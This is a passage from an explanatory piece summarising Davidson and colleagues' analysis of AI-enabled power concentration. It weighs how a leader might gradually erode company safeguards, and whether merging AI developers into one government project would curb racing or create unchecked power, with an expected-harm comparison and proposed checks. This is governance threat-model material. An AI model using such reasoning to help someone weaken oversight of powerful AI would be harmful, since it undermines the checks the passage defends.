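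This reply is persuasive about opportunists. It is less persuasive about a leader who controls both the company and its board, because he can weaken the safeguards gradually and give a sensible business reason each time. Many of the proposed measures would slow research, which gives him plenty of such reasons. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to develop versions that slow research less, and to do so early, while nobody has much to gain from removing the safeguards.

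They also identify a conflict between the remedy for rivalry and the remedy for ambition. A government could end the race within its own borders by merging all the companies into one project. That would ease the pressure to cut corners and could make the technology easier to protect from theft. But whoever ran the project would have no competitor able to check its systems or match its power.

In the expected-harm example, such a merger might leave 30 units of harm if the cause is situational, the same as a joint limit, but 150 if it is personal, which is worse than doing nothing. The cap would be the better choice once the chance of a personal cause passed 12.5%. Few people who have looked closely at the heads of AI companies, or at heads of state, would put that chance lower. If a government decided it needed a single project, Davidson and colleagues would want legislators and courts to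 oversee it, several organisations to sell access to its systems, and no official to be able to make the largest decisions alone.
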